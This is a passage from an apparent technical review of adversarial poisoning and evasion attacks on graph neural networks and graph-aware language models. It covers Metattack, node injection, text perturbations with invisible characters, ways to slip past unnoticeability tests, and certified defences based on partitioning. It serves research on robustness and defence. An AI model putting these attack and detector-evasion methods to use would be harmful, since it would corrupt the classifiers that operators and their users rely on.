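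Features from language models gave little protection against SGA, a targeted attack that uses simplified gradients in the target's neighbourhood. SGA lowered the GCN's accuracy on its Tape-arxiv23 targets, which all had more than ten edges, from 68.5% to 24.8% with word-based features, from 76.9% to 37.4% with TAPE and from 77.8% to 44.2% with E5-Large.

A language model's original training data may have included Cora or PubMed, perhaps with their labels. Ma and colleagues added Tape-arxiv23 because its papers were published after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ends. This safeguard is weaker for the sources released in 2024. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned E5-Large, taking between 0% and 100% of its training examples from the test data. More overlap raised accuracy but hardly changed the relative loss under attack, and the advantage over word-based features remained even with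 no overlap. This experiment tested leakage during fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about leakage in the original training.

### Language models that predict the class

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked two graph-aware language models, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*. LLaGA arranges a node's sampled neighbours, and their neighbours, in a tree of fixed shape, fills the gaps with placeholders and converts the tree into input for the language model Vicuna-7B. GraphPrompter encodes the graph with a GAT and passes the encoding and the node's text to LLaMA-2.

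They changed 10% of the edges with Metattack or Nettack, and made Nettack a global attack by applying it to one target node after another. For poisoning, they rebuilt LLaGA's trees from the altered graph and encoded that graph again for GraphPrompter. They then retrained each model's projector but left the language model's own weights unchanged. They also used the altered graphs for evasion.

| Model and graph | Clean | Metattack, poisoning | Metattack, evasion |
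|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 89% | 79% | 44% |
| LLaGA, Citeseer | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 90% | 89% | 73% |
| GraphPrompter, Citeseer | 70% | 65% | 56% |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 90% | 85% | 77% |

GraphPrompter had only 60% accuracy on the clean Cora graph, so its robustness there would be of little use. Poisoning with Nettack lowered LLaGA's accuracy by 2, 7 and 1 points on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The standard deviations over three runs were mostly between 2 and 8 points, so the smallest drops can't be interpreted.

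Olatunji and colleagues attribute the limited effect of poisoning to robust representations and the context that the language model adds. The number of labels could also explain it, because they trained on 60% of the nodes. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary GCN with labels for half of Cora's nodes, Metattack with the same 10% budget lowered its accuracy by only 4.2 points, while LLaGA lost 10 points in Olatunji and colleagues' test. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but without a GCN in the same test, there is no reason to think LLaGA is more robust than a GCN.

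The large number of labels may also explain why evasion did more harm than poisoning, the reverse of what Zügner and Günnemann found when they swapped a GCN's weights. If most nodes are training nodes, a projector trained on the altered graph can learn to handle the kind of neighbourhood it is tested on, unlike a projector trained on the clean graph.

Replacing Vicuna with LLaMA-2 in LLaGA made almost no difference: accuracy on Cora after poisoning was 77% instead of 79%. How the system encodes the graph mattered more. LLaGA uses placeholders to fill gaps in a node's tree, and Olatunji and colleagues designed an attack that adds edges so that distant, highly connected nodes fill those gaps instead. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, poisoning with this attack cut accuracy from 73% to 42%. The algorithm doesn't limit the number of added edges, so the result isn't comparable with a 10%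 attack, but the attack exploits a weakness that Metattack's surrogate doesn't have.

Their defence, GaLGuard, combines three steps. GPT-4 Turbo corrects suspicious spelling in the node texts, a filter removes edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors, and a version of GNNGuard reduces the influence of the doubtful edges that remain. After Metattack poisoning, GaLGuard raised GraphPrompter's accuracy from 65% to 68% on Citeseer and from 85% to 89% on PubMed, close to its accuracy without poisoning. The Citeseer gain is smaller than the spread between runs. Metattack changes only edges, not text, so any recovery should come from the edge filter and the GNNGuard step, which are both older ideas.

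### Finding false edges from the text

Zhang and colleagues use a language model on the edges themselves. Their defence, LLM4RGNN, which they presented at a conference in August 2025, works as follows:

1. Attack a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and the min-max attack, so that the false edges are known.
2. Give GPT-4 the texts at both ends of an edge and ask for a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 to 6. Keep only the answers that agree with the truth. The resulting dataset covers 26,518 edges.
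3. Fine-tune a smaller model, such as Mistral-7B, on these answers. On a newly attacked graph, this model scores every edge, and the defence deletes those with low scores.
4. Train a small network to imitate the scores from text vectors, and use it to add edges that the attacker may have deleted.

The smaller models keep the cost down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that querying GPT-4 about every pair of nodes in PubMed would cost $9.72 million, or about 2.5 cents per pair. They report that, after an attack on 40% of the edges, accuracy with the defence was in some cases higher than accuracy on the clean graph without it. This is possible because the defence can also add useful edges that the original graph lacked. But it was trained on examples of Metattack's changes. An attacker who knew about the defence could join papers that have related texts but belong to different classes.

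Ma and colleagues tested a much simpler filter, which deletes an edge if the language-model vectors of the two nodes it connects have a cosine similarity below a threshold. It applies the idea behind Jaccard-GCN to better features. After Metattack with a 20% budget, the filter raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2% on PubMed, from 84.3% to 86.3% on Ogbn-products and from 71.3% to 74.9% on Tape-arxiv23. All three filtered accuracies are above the clean accuracy. On Cora the filter made almost no difference (77.9% against 78.0%).

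On PubMed, accuracy after filtering was 94.2% whether the graph had been attacked with Metattack, DICE or PGA. TAPE's vectors nearly separate the classes by themselves, so the filter deletes most links between different classes, whether genuine or added by the attack, and the original edges matter little. The other two defences compared, RGCN and SimP-GCN, used word-based features, so their worse results don't show that the filter itself is better. Ma and colleagues didn't test an attack tailored to the filter.

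### Where the gains come from

The PubMed results allow a rough separation of the causes. Ma and colleagues measured how often the nodes with the most similar vectors belong to the same class, a test of the text features that ignores the edges. The table compares this share with the points of accuracy lost to Metattack at 20%:

| Features | Similar nodes in the same class | Loss, GCN | Loss, GraphSAGE |
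|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 75.7% | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 76.2% | 14.8 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 82.3% | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 82.7% | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| KEA | 83.1% | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| SimTeG | 83.5% | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| TAPE | 91.8% | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| ModernBERT | 93.1% | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| E5-Large | 93.4% | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Only the three feature sources above 90% clearly reduced a GCN's losses. LLaMA-2's vectors separated the classes barely better than word-based features and gave the GCN no protection, so the quality of the features matters more than the size of the model that produced them.

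The way the network uses the graph matters at least as much. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average over its neighbours, whereas a GCN always mixes the two, however good the node's own text is. Keeping them separate was enough on its own to cut the loss by more than half with word-based features, and with E5-Large it cut the loss from 8.4 points to 0.2. Ma and colleagues don't test a classifier without edges on these vectors, which would be a useful comparison. Judging by the shares in the table, it could well beat the poisoned GCN, whose accuracy with E5-Large was 84.7%.

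The size of the third effect, a mismatch between surrogate and victim, is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues planned their attack on word-based features, Olatunji and colleagues planned theirs on a linearised GCN, and Ma and colleagues don't state which features their surrogate used. Related evidence suggests that the mismatch can matter. *Intruding with Words*, which describes attacks that add new nodes with their own text, reports that defenders can easily strengthen their defences by changing how they embed text or by using a language model as the predictor. The mismatch could also partly explain GraphSAGE's small losses, since GraphSAGE differs from the surrogate too. An attacker could remove much of the mismatch with little effort, because the attacker already has the texts and computing LLaMA-2 vectors for all of PubMed took Ma and colleagues about an hour. Until someone runs Metattack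 using the same kind of features as the victim, the smaller losses are an optimistic estimate of robustness.

A model that depends less on edges depends more on text, which an attacker can also change. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with rewritten sentences in the training texts, the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large features fell from 84.7% to 77.1% on PubMed, while the one with word-based features lost less than a point. Olatunji and colleagues used invisible control characters to reorder letters without changing how the text looks. Poisoning Citeseer this way lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 71% to 46%, compared with 63% after Metattack. *TrustGLM* (2025), a study of graph-aware language models on six datasets, found that replacing a few words with near-synonyms seriously damaged performance, as did shuffling the list of possible classes in the prompt.

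## Proofs of robustness to poisoned edges

A certificate proves that a model's prediction for a node stays the same under every change within a stated budget. The certified accuracy at that budget is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this share, so it is a lower bound on the model's worst-case accuracy. Attacks on the same model give only an upper bound, and the true worst case lies between the two.

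Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the main certificate for poisoned edges in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They claim the first guarantees against such attacks that are better than those of a classifier without edges. Their method gives no guarantee for an ordinary GCN once an attacker changes even one edge, so they replace the GCN with a model built for the proof.

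### Why poisoning is harder to certify than evasion

A proof of robustness to evasion bounds how much the output of a model with known, fixed weights can change. Poisoning can also change the weights, so a proof has to cover all the weights that training could produce on any graph the attacker is allowed to create, and no formula gives a neural network's trained weights from its graph.

Randomised smoothing, a common method for proving robustness to evasion attacks, takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. A few changed edges can shift this vote only slightly, because the clean and attacked graphs produce mostly the same random copies. However, noise that flips every pair of nodes with the same probability would add too many false edges to a sparse graph. In Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would add about 39,000 false edges to the 7,981 real ones. *Efficient Robustness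 Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) introduced a smoothing certificate that accounts for sparsity by using noise that can be much more likely to delete an existing edge than to add a false one. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the size of the input.

That certificate applied to models that were already trained. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how others extend smoothing to poisoning by treating training and prediction as one function. This requires training a separate model on each random copy of the graph, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

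Another option is to study a model whose training has a known outcome. The neural tangent kernel, a matrix of similarities between nodes, determines what an infinitely wide network learns. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Gosch and other colleagues used this kernel to turn the bilevel problem into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove bounds. Their certificate covers poisoned node features but not poisoned edges. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* uses the same kernel to cover poisoned labels, but it doesn't cover edges either, and Gosch and colleagues report that it can't handle more than 100 to 200 labelled nodes.

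The method that covers poisoned edges comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) split the training set into separate parts, trained a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. An inserted image ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote, whatever it does to that classifier's training. The paper certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

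### Splitting the edges and counting votes

Gosch and colleagues apply this to a graph as follows:

1. Assign each edge to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the edge and the node features into a seemingly random number.
2. Train a GNN on each part, using all the nodes, features and labels but only that part's edges.
3. In each part, add synthetic edges between nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class.
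4. Train a second GNN on the part's real and synthetic edges.
5. Let the $k$ second GNNs vote on each test node. A tie goes to the class with the lower number.

The part an edge is assigned to doesn't depend on which other edges exist, so inserting or deleting an edge alters one part and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving one end of an edge amounts to a deletion and an insertion, so it can alter two parts. Training has to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that an unaltered part always produces the same classifier. The synthetic edges don't weaken the proof, because generating them for one part doesn't use any other part's edges.

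Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The prediction can't change if the number $r$ of insertions and deletions satisfies

$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The lead is halved because a corrupted classifier can switch its vote from the winner to the rival, reducing the lead by two.

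Suppose 20 classifiers cast 4 votes for class 1, 12 for class 2 and 4 for class 3, so class 2 wins. Class 1 is the closer rival because it would win a tie, so the bound is $\lfloor(12-5)/2\rfloor=3$. After three changed edges, class 2 still wins by at least 9 to 7. Four could produce an 8–8 tie, which class 1 would win. The node's predicted class therefore stays the same after any three insertions or deletions, or after one moved edge and one insertion.

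The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker picks edges, so it also holds against someone who knows the hash function and every training setting. It assumes that the features and labels are clean. Gosch and colleagues also split the labels to cover label and edge poisoning at once, but on the smaller graphs this left hardly any certified accuracy against even one changed label or edge.

### Too few edges to split

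With $k$ parts, no node can tolerate more than $k/2$ changed edges, even if the vote is unanimous. A large guarantee therefore needs many parts, but citation graphs have few edges to share among them. Gosch and colleagues mostly use 800 parts. The table gives the number of real edges per part and the clean accuracy, in per cent, of models trained without splitting. All models had labels for 30% of the nodes. The MLP ignores the edges, and APPNP is a GNN that spreads an MLP's predictions over the graph.

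| Graph | Edges | Edges per part | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7,981 | 10 | 74.0 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| Citeseer | 3,668 | 5 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 5,069 | 6 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| PubMed | 44,324 | 55 | 73.1 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

With only ten edges among 2,810 nodes, almost every node has no neighbour, and a GCN on a graph with no edges is the same as an MLP. Without synthetic edges, the vote on Cora-ML was less accurate than an MLP once there were more than about 30 parts. A certificate for such a vote is worthless, because the MLP is more accurate and false edges can't affect it.

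The synthetic edges give each part a dense graph to learn from, with up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph. On Cora-ML, each part has about 160,000 synthetic edges and ten real ones. The synthetic edges help only if linked nodes tend to share a class. On artificial graphs, the benefit began when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and was strong above 70%, a level Cora exceeds at 81%.

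This makes it unclear how much the real edges contribute. Gosch and colleagues compare their ensemble with a plain MLP, which doesn't learn from unlabelled nodes. A GNN could also be trained on an empty graph with synthetic edges added from the MLP's predictions. It would be just as immune to false edges, and it would closely resemble a classifier that has ten real edges. Part of the gain over the MLP may therefore come from learning on unlabelled nodes rather than from the citations.

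The same doubt applies to their remark that $k$ has no theoretical upper limit. With more parts than edges, some parts must be empty. Raising $k$ further makes the ensemble more robust mainly by making it depend less on the graph.

### Certified accuracy and its price

Li, Pang and colleagues had already applied partitioning to graphs in 2025, with a method called PGNNCert. One version assigns whole edges to parts, as above. The other treats each edge as two directed edges and groups these by the node they start from. An attacker can then add a node with any number of edges and still corrupt only one classifier through the features that node sends out. However, changing an ordinary edge can corrupt two classifiers.

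With 60 parts, the second version had 67.5% accuracy on the clean Cora-ML graph and 58.8% certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 25. Li, Pang and colleagues describe this size as a total of 25 edges and nodes. But their theorem counts every changed edge twice, so a size of 25 covers only 12 edges, or 0.14% of the 8,416 in their copy of the graph. The version that assigns whole edges can cover at most 25 edges with the default 50 parts.

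Splitting lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML, and by at most three points on the other three node-classification graphs. However, when Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's code with 60 parts, its certified accuracy was lower than an MLP's on every graph they tried. They also dispute its guarantee for poisoned features in node classification, because every node appears in all the parts. That objection doesn't affect the guarantee for edges.

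For their own method, Gosch and colleagues plot certified accuracy against edge changes as curves, without a table of values, and cut off each curve where it falls below the MLP. Each curve starts at the ensemble's clean accuracy, which was about 76% whether its members used a GCN, a GAT or APPNP. On Cora-ML, a curve that starts there can fall only two percentage points before the MLP, which ignores the citations, is more accurate. The range is wider on Cora, where the MLP is less accurate.

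An operator who uses an ensemble loses more accuracy than the GCN results suggest. APPNP trained on the whole graph reached 83% to 87% on every graph except Citeseer, so an ensemble at 76% would be at least seven points less accurate before any attack. On Citeseer, the MLP was more accurate than the GCN trained on the whole graph, so there is little reason to use a GCN there.

### Certified budgets and Metattack's budgets

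The next table shows the vote lead a certificate requires on Cora-ML with 800 parts, alongside the error rate of an undefended GCN after the Meta-Self attack in the 2019 experiments.

| Edges changed | Share of edges | GCN error after Meta-Self | Vote lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.6% | any |
| 80 | 1% | 17.0% | 160 |
| 399 | 5% | 24.5% | 798 |
| 798 | 10% | 34.5% | more than 800 |

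Metattack's damage becomes clear somewhere between 80 and 399 changed edges. PGNNCert certifies predictions against 12, roughly 7 to 33 times fewer. The ensemble with 800 parts can in principle certify against 400, slightly more than Metattack's 5% budget of 399, but at that budget it covers only nodes on which at least 799 of the 800 classifiers agree. To beat the MLP there, an ensemble with 76% clean accuracy would need that much agreement on about 97% of the nodes it classifies correctly. If 10% of the edges are changed, the 800-part ensemble can't certify any nodes.

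The shortfall is larger on PubMed, where 400 edges are only 0.9% of the graph and the attacks described earlier changed about 2,200. Reaching 2,200 would take more than 4,400 parts, each with about ten real edges. Gosch and colleagues measured 9.3 seconds of training per part on PubMed with as many synthetic edges as real ones, so 4,400 parts would take about 11 hours on their single graphics card. Training that many parts is therefore possible on PubMed, but their method doesn't scale well to the citation graph with 169,343 papers.

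The accuracies differ less than the budgets. After Meta-Self changed 399 edges, the undefended GCN still classified 75.5% of test nodes correctly, about the same share as the certified ensemble does on a clean graph, even though the GCN had only a third as many labels. But the 75.5% was measured under one attack, whereas a certified accuracy holds for every attack within its budget.

### Weak proofs or weak attacks

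These comparisons pair an attack on one model with a proof about another, so they don't give upper and lower bounds on the true robustness of either. Gosch and colleagues provide both bounds for the ensemble. They used Meta-PGD to poison the graph against an ordinary GCN, then trained the 800-part ensemble on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy falls as the number of changed edges grows, so its true robustness could be anywhere between the two.

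The attack is probably weak. It was a transferred attack, and SVD-GCN had passed that kind of test before a tailored attack broke it. Differentiating through hundreds of separate training runs and the splitting of the edges is difficult, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to do it. PGNNCert's own test with Metattack is even less informative. PGNNCert's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.1% after 40 changes to edges and nodes, but twice as many edge changes lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

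The proof is also pessimistic. It assumes that each changed edge flips its classifier's vote to the strongest rival class. It also treats each test node separately, which in effect lets the attacker use a different poisoned graph for every node, whereas a real global attack must use the same graph for all of them.

Some evidence suggests that the voting scheme itself isn't very wasteful. With 5% of the labels poisoned on a two-class version of Cora-ML, it certified 66.5% of test nodes, close to the 68.7% from the exact kernel certificate. However, the first figure varied by 17.8 points between runs, and the two methods certify different models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples among $N$. If that holds, partitioning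 with such a learner is optimal up to a constant factor, and better guarantees have to come mainly from classifiers that need less data. The synthetic edges are an attempt to reduce that need. But the conjecture concerns separate training examples, whereas edges belong to a single graph, and the constant factor could be large.

One could measure part of the certificate's pessimism without gradients by inserting different false edges into a part, one at a time. After each insertion, one would retrain the part and count the test nodes on which its vote changes. Retraining a single part took about two seconds in the lightest setting. Each of the 800 parts has about 4,900 pairs of nodes on Cora-ML, so an attacker who knows the hash function can easily place one false edge in every part. If a single edge rarely changes any votes, the ensemble is probably much more robust than its certificate guarantees.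 If a well-chosen edge often changes many, an attacker could combine such edges across the parts, and the certificate may be close to the ensemble's actual robustness.

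## How realistic the threat model is

The attacker in the 2019 experiments sees the whole graph and every training label, may add or remove any edge, and counts as unnoticed if the degree distribution barely changes. Later work gives reasons to doubt each of these assumptions, as well as the unstated assumption that the attacked nodes still belong to their original classes.

### The test on node degrees

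The test that Metattack takes over from Nettack assumes that node degrees follow a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have a degree of at least $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha\approx1+n\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}.$$

They do this for the original degrees, the altered degrees and the two lists combined, and then compare the log-likelihoods $\ell$ of the three fits:

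$$\Lambda=2\big(\ell_{\text{original}}+\ell_{\text{altered}}-\ell_{\text{combined}}\big).$$

If one exponent describes both lists about as well as two separate exponents do, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. For two large samples from the same power law, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would raise the alarm above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues set the limit at 0.004 because they worried more about missing a manipulated graph than about false alarms. (Their printed log-likelihood adds a multiple of the summed log degrees where a power law requires subtracting it, so anyone reimplementing the test should check the sign.)

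With 2,000 nodes in each fit, this limit lets $\alpha-1$ change by only about 0.2%. But the estimate depends only on the average log degree of the nodes in the fit. An extra edge at a well-connected node raises that average, while an extra edge that lifts a node up to $d_{\min}$ lowers it by adding a low value to the fit. By combining the two, an attacker can add many edges and barely change the exponent.

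This may be why the test made so little difference to Meta-Self's damage on Citeseer, the only graph for which Zügner and Günnemann show the comparison. They conclude that researchers should always enforce the test, since it makes attacks harder to notice and leaves them effective. For the operator, though, a test that weakens the attack so little offers little protection.

The test also doesn't measure which nodes an edge joins. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) start with one edge between two nodes of class A and another between two nodes of class B, then swap one end of each so that both edges run between the classes. All four nodes keep their degrees. Repeating the swap can turn a graph in which neighbours mostly share a class into one in which they mostly don't, while $\Lambda$ stays at exactly zero.

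*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposed another measure, degree assortativity, which describes how strongly nodes tend to link to others of similar degree. The same swap doesn't change it if the exchanged edge endpoints have equal degrees.

### Checking whether neighbours are alike

A more natural check on a citation graph is whether linked papers resemble each other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the homophily of a node $u$ from the features alone, because an attacker doesn't know all the labels:

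$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}}\Big).$$

They call an attack unnoticeable if the distribution of $h_u$ over all nodes shifts by less than a chosen amount. In their tests, which used models with fixed weights, edge changes shifted this distribution only slightly. *Disttack* (2024), a paper on attacking distributed training, reports a significant shift under Metattack. It attributes the shift to Metattack maximising the rank of the adjacency matrix, but Metattack maximises a loss, and the higher rank is a side effect.

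A measure taken over the whole graph can easily miss a concentrated attack. In Gosch and colleagues' version of Cora, 81% of the 5,278 edges join nodes of the same class. Adding 263 cross-class edges, a 5% budget, lowers that share only to 77%. But if every false edge touches one of the 271 labelled nodes, the share among edges touching those nodes falls to about 65%. Checking the labelled nodes separately would therefore be more sensitive to Metattack.

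Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can evade four existing measures: two based on degrees, one on homophily and one on clustering coefficients. They used PGD to generate four times as many false edges as the budget allowed on Cora, then kept the ones that changed a given measure least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, none of the measures flagged such an attack until it had added more than 10% of the edges. Nettack's stricter cut-off would flag attacks sooner, but it could also flag the ordinary growth of a real network.

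Their alternative is a model called LEO that scores each edge separately. It trains on the attacked graph, treating existing edges as genuine and random unlinked pairs of nodes as false edges, and drops the least plausible existing edges from its training examples during training. It doesn't need a clean copy of the graph, which an operator who received poisoned data wouldn't have. The table compares LEO with two simpler detectors after Metattack with a 10% budget. Each number in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random false edge as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

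| Detector | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node degrees | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Feature similarity | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| LEO | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

On the three citation graphs, node degrees reveal little about the attack and feature similarity reveals a lot, as expected from the criticism of the degree test. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages in which neighbours usually belong to different classes, degrees reveal more than feature similarity, so neither statistic works on every graph.

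Even with a detector that scores 0.89, an operator couldn't delete only the false edges. A detector of about this quality might catch 80% of them while also flagging 20% of the real ones. With 100 false edges and 1,000 real ones, it would flag 80 false edges and 200 real ones. This would narrow an investigator's search, but most of the flagged edges would be real.

### Whether the correct class changes

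An altered image counts as an adversarial example only if it still shows the same object. Graph attacks similarly assume that changing edges leaves a node's correct class the same, but nobody can check this by looking at the graph. Gosch and colleagues argue that changing a few edges often does change the correct class, so that a model that changes its prediction hasn't made a mistake.

To measure this, they generated graphs from a known random process, a contextual stochastic block model. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class have an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, which gives a node about as many edges of each kind as in Cora. The features come from two overlapping normal distributions whose means are $K$ standard deviations apart. Because the process is known, one can calculate a node's most probable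 class from its features and edges. This calculation, the Bayes classifier, serves as the reference for the correct class.

An edge to a class is 4.2 times as likely if the node belongs to that class. Suppose a node has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, and $K=1$. The edges favour its own class by $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1, and typical features raise this to about 29 to 1. After two false edges to the other class, the node has three neighbours in each class, and only its features still favour the original class, by 1.6 to 1. A third false edge makes the other class more probable.

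For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs. They connected each new node to nodes of the other class. The last four columns give the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changed.

| $K$ | Best accuracy without edges | Best accuracy with edges | 1 false edge | 2 | 4 | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 66.6 | 99.4 |
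| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4 | 14.1 | 47.0 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The last column matches the budget in Nettack's main test. Where the features are weak, an attacker who uses the whole budget on cross-class edges almost always changes the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its old prediction after the correct answer has changed. With a budget equal to the node's degree and $K=0.5$, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. The ranking of models by robustness stayed the same under strong attacks but could change significantly under weak ones.

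The argument depends on what a class means. The Bayes classifier treats false edges as if they had arisen naturally. If the class is a paper's topic, false citations don't change that topic, so the attack still harms the operator, who gets a wrong answer even though the model has made the best inference from the corrupted evidence. If the class is membership of a community, new links may change which community a node belongs to.

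The study covers evasion attacks on single nodes, and its findings apply less to global poisoning. Gosch and colleagues point out that a 5% budget on Cora lets an attacker make 263 changes anywhere, including many on one node. But Metattack mostly connects labelled nodes to unlabelled ones. If each change gave a different unlabelled node one false edge, and 9% of those nodes changed class as in the table's first row, about 24 of some 2,400 unlabelled nodes, or 1%, would have a new correct class, whereas Metattack typically lowers a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about seven percentage points at this budget. The 1% estimate is rough, because an attacker who looked for nodes whose correct class depends on one edge could change many more.

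The weight swap in the 2019 paper is better evidence. The poisoned weights lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 33 points, and changed classes can't explain that drop because every test node had its original neighbours. The argument about changed classes does apply to the labelled nodes, whose given labels may no longer fit their altered neighbourhoods. Training on those nodes would then resemble training on wrong labels.

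### Who could edit the graph

Nettack's threat model was more realistic than Metattack's in one respect. Every change had to involve a node the attacker controlled, whereas Metattack may change the edge between any two nodes. The Nettack paper gives the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to influence how another is classified.

In a citation network, most of the information an attacker needs is public. Authors decide what their own papers cite, but changing other people's references would require control of the database or of a copy that others use. Tampering with a shared dataset is therefore the most plausible match for Metattack's assumptions.

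Social and transaction networks fit this threat model less well. An account holder can create links or make payments from that account, but can't add or erase links between strangers, and usually sees only a small part of the network. The operator's training labels, such as which accounts its staff have judged fraudulent, are normally private. Li and colleagues found that Metattack did little more damage than random changes when the attacker didn't know which nodes had labels. Even the attacker in the 2019 subgraph experiment, who saw only 30% of the nodes, knew all the labelled ones.

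The goal of lowering overall accuracy is also unusual. It would suit a saboteur or a competitor, but a fraudster wants a few accounts to pass as honest, which calls for a targeted attack.

### Adding nodes instead of editing edges

In a node injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes and links them to existing ones without changing the existing nodes or edges. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) argue that this is feasible where people can open accounts but can't alter historical records. Their attacker doesn't see the model's weights or structure and learns only from the scores the model returns for a limited number of queries.

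The method, TIRBA, uses reinforcement learning to choose the new node's features and edges, rewarding each increase in the loss on the target's original prediction. To guide the search, it moves the features towards the average of the class that the model ranks second for the target. In the main tests, the attacker added one node with one edge per target. Lan and Yuan report that TIRBA had the highest misclassification rates of the injection methods they compared, approaching 94% on PubMed.

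This supports the claim that an attacker can do harm without editing existing edges, but it doesn't test Metattack's threat, because the attack comes after training and targets one node at a time. All four datasets are citation networks, although the motivating example is fake accounts. With a budget of one edge, that edge always goes to the target, so these experiments don't test the method's learned choice of edges. They also assume that the link succeeds, but a person may decline a stranger's request.

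Chen and colleagues prove that, on a linearised GNN with fixed weights, the best injection attack is at least as harmful as the best edge attack, counting each injected node as one change even though it brings several edges. For any false edge between $u$ and $v$, an attacker can inject a node linked to both and choose its features so that the model gives $u$ the same output as the false edge would. Optimising the features further can then increase the damage.

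The same freedom makes injected nodes conspicuous, because optimising their features for damage makes them unlike their neighbours. GNNGuard, a defence that filters out dissimilar neighbours, removed almost all the harm from injection, while edge attacks still did some. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity between neighbours, and the attack worked against such defences again. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), an attack on graphs of news sharing caused no significant fall in homophily because it linked in other real users with their features unchanged. Injection isn't inherently stealthier than editing edges, as Lan and Yuan suggest, but an attacker can design it to be.

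### Worst-case tests and real attacks

A test can be useful even if no real attacker has the powers it assumes. Zügner and colleagues justified assuming full knowledge of the data as a way to analyse the worst case, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses the same reasoning for its adaptive tests. A model that keeps its accuracy under every possible change to 399 edges also keeps it against an attacker who can change only some of those edges.

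This reasoning doesn't extend to node injection, because adding nodes isn't a weaker form of editing edges. A model could withstand every edge change within a budget and still fail when an attacker adds nodes. A failure in the worst case also doesn't show how much damage someone with a few accounts and no access to the labels could do.

Researchers tested Metattack and its successors on research datasets that they had altered themselves, so the experiments don't show whether anyone has poisoned the edges used to train a deployed graph neural network. Zügner and colleagues mention spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. These people do falsify data of this kind, but that is different from choosing edges to spoil a model's training.

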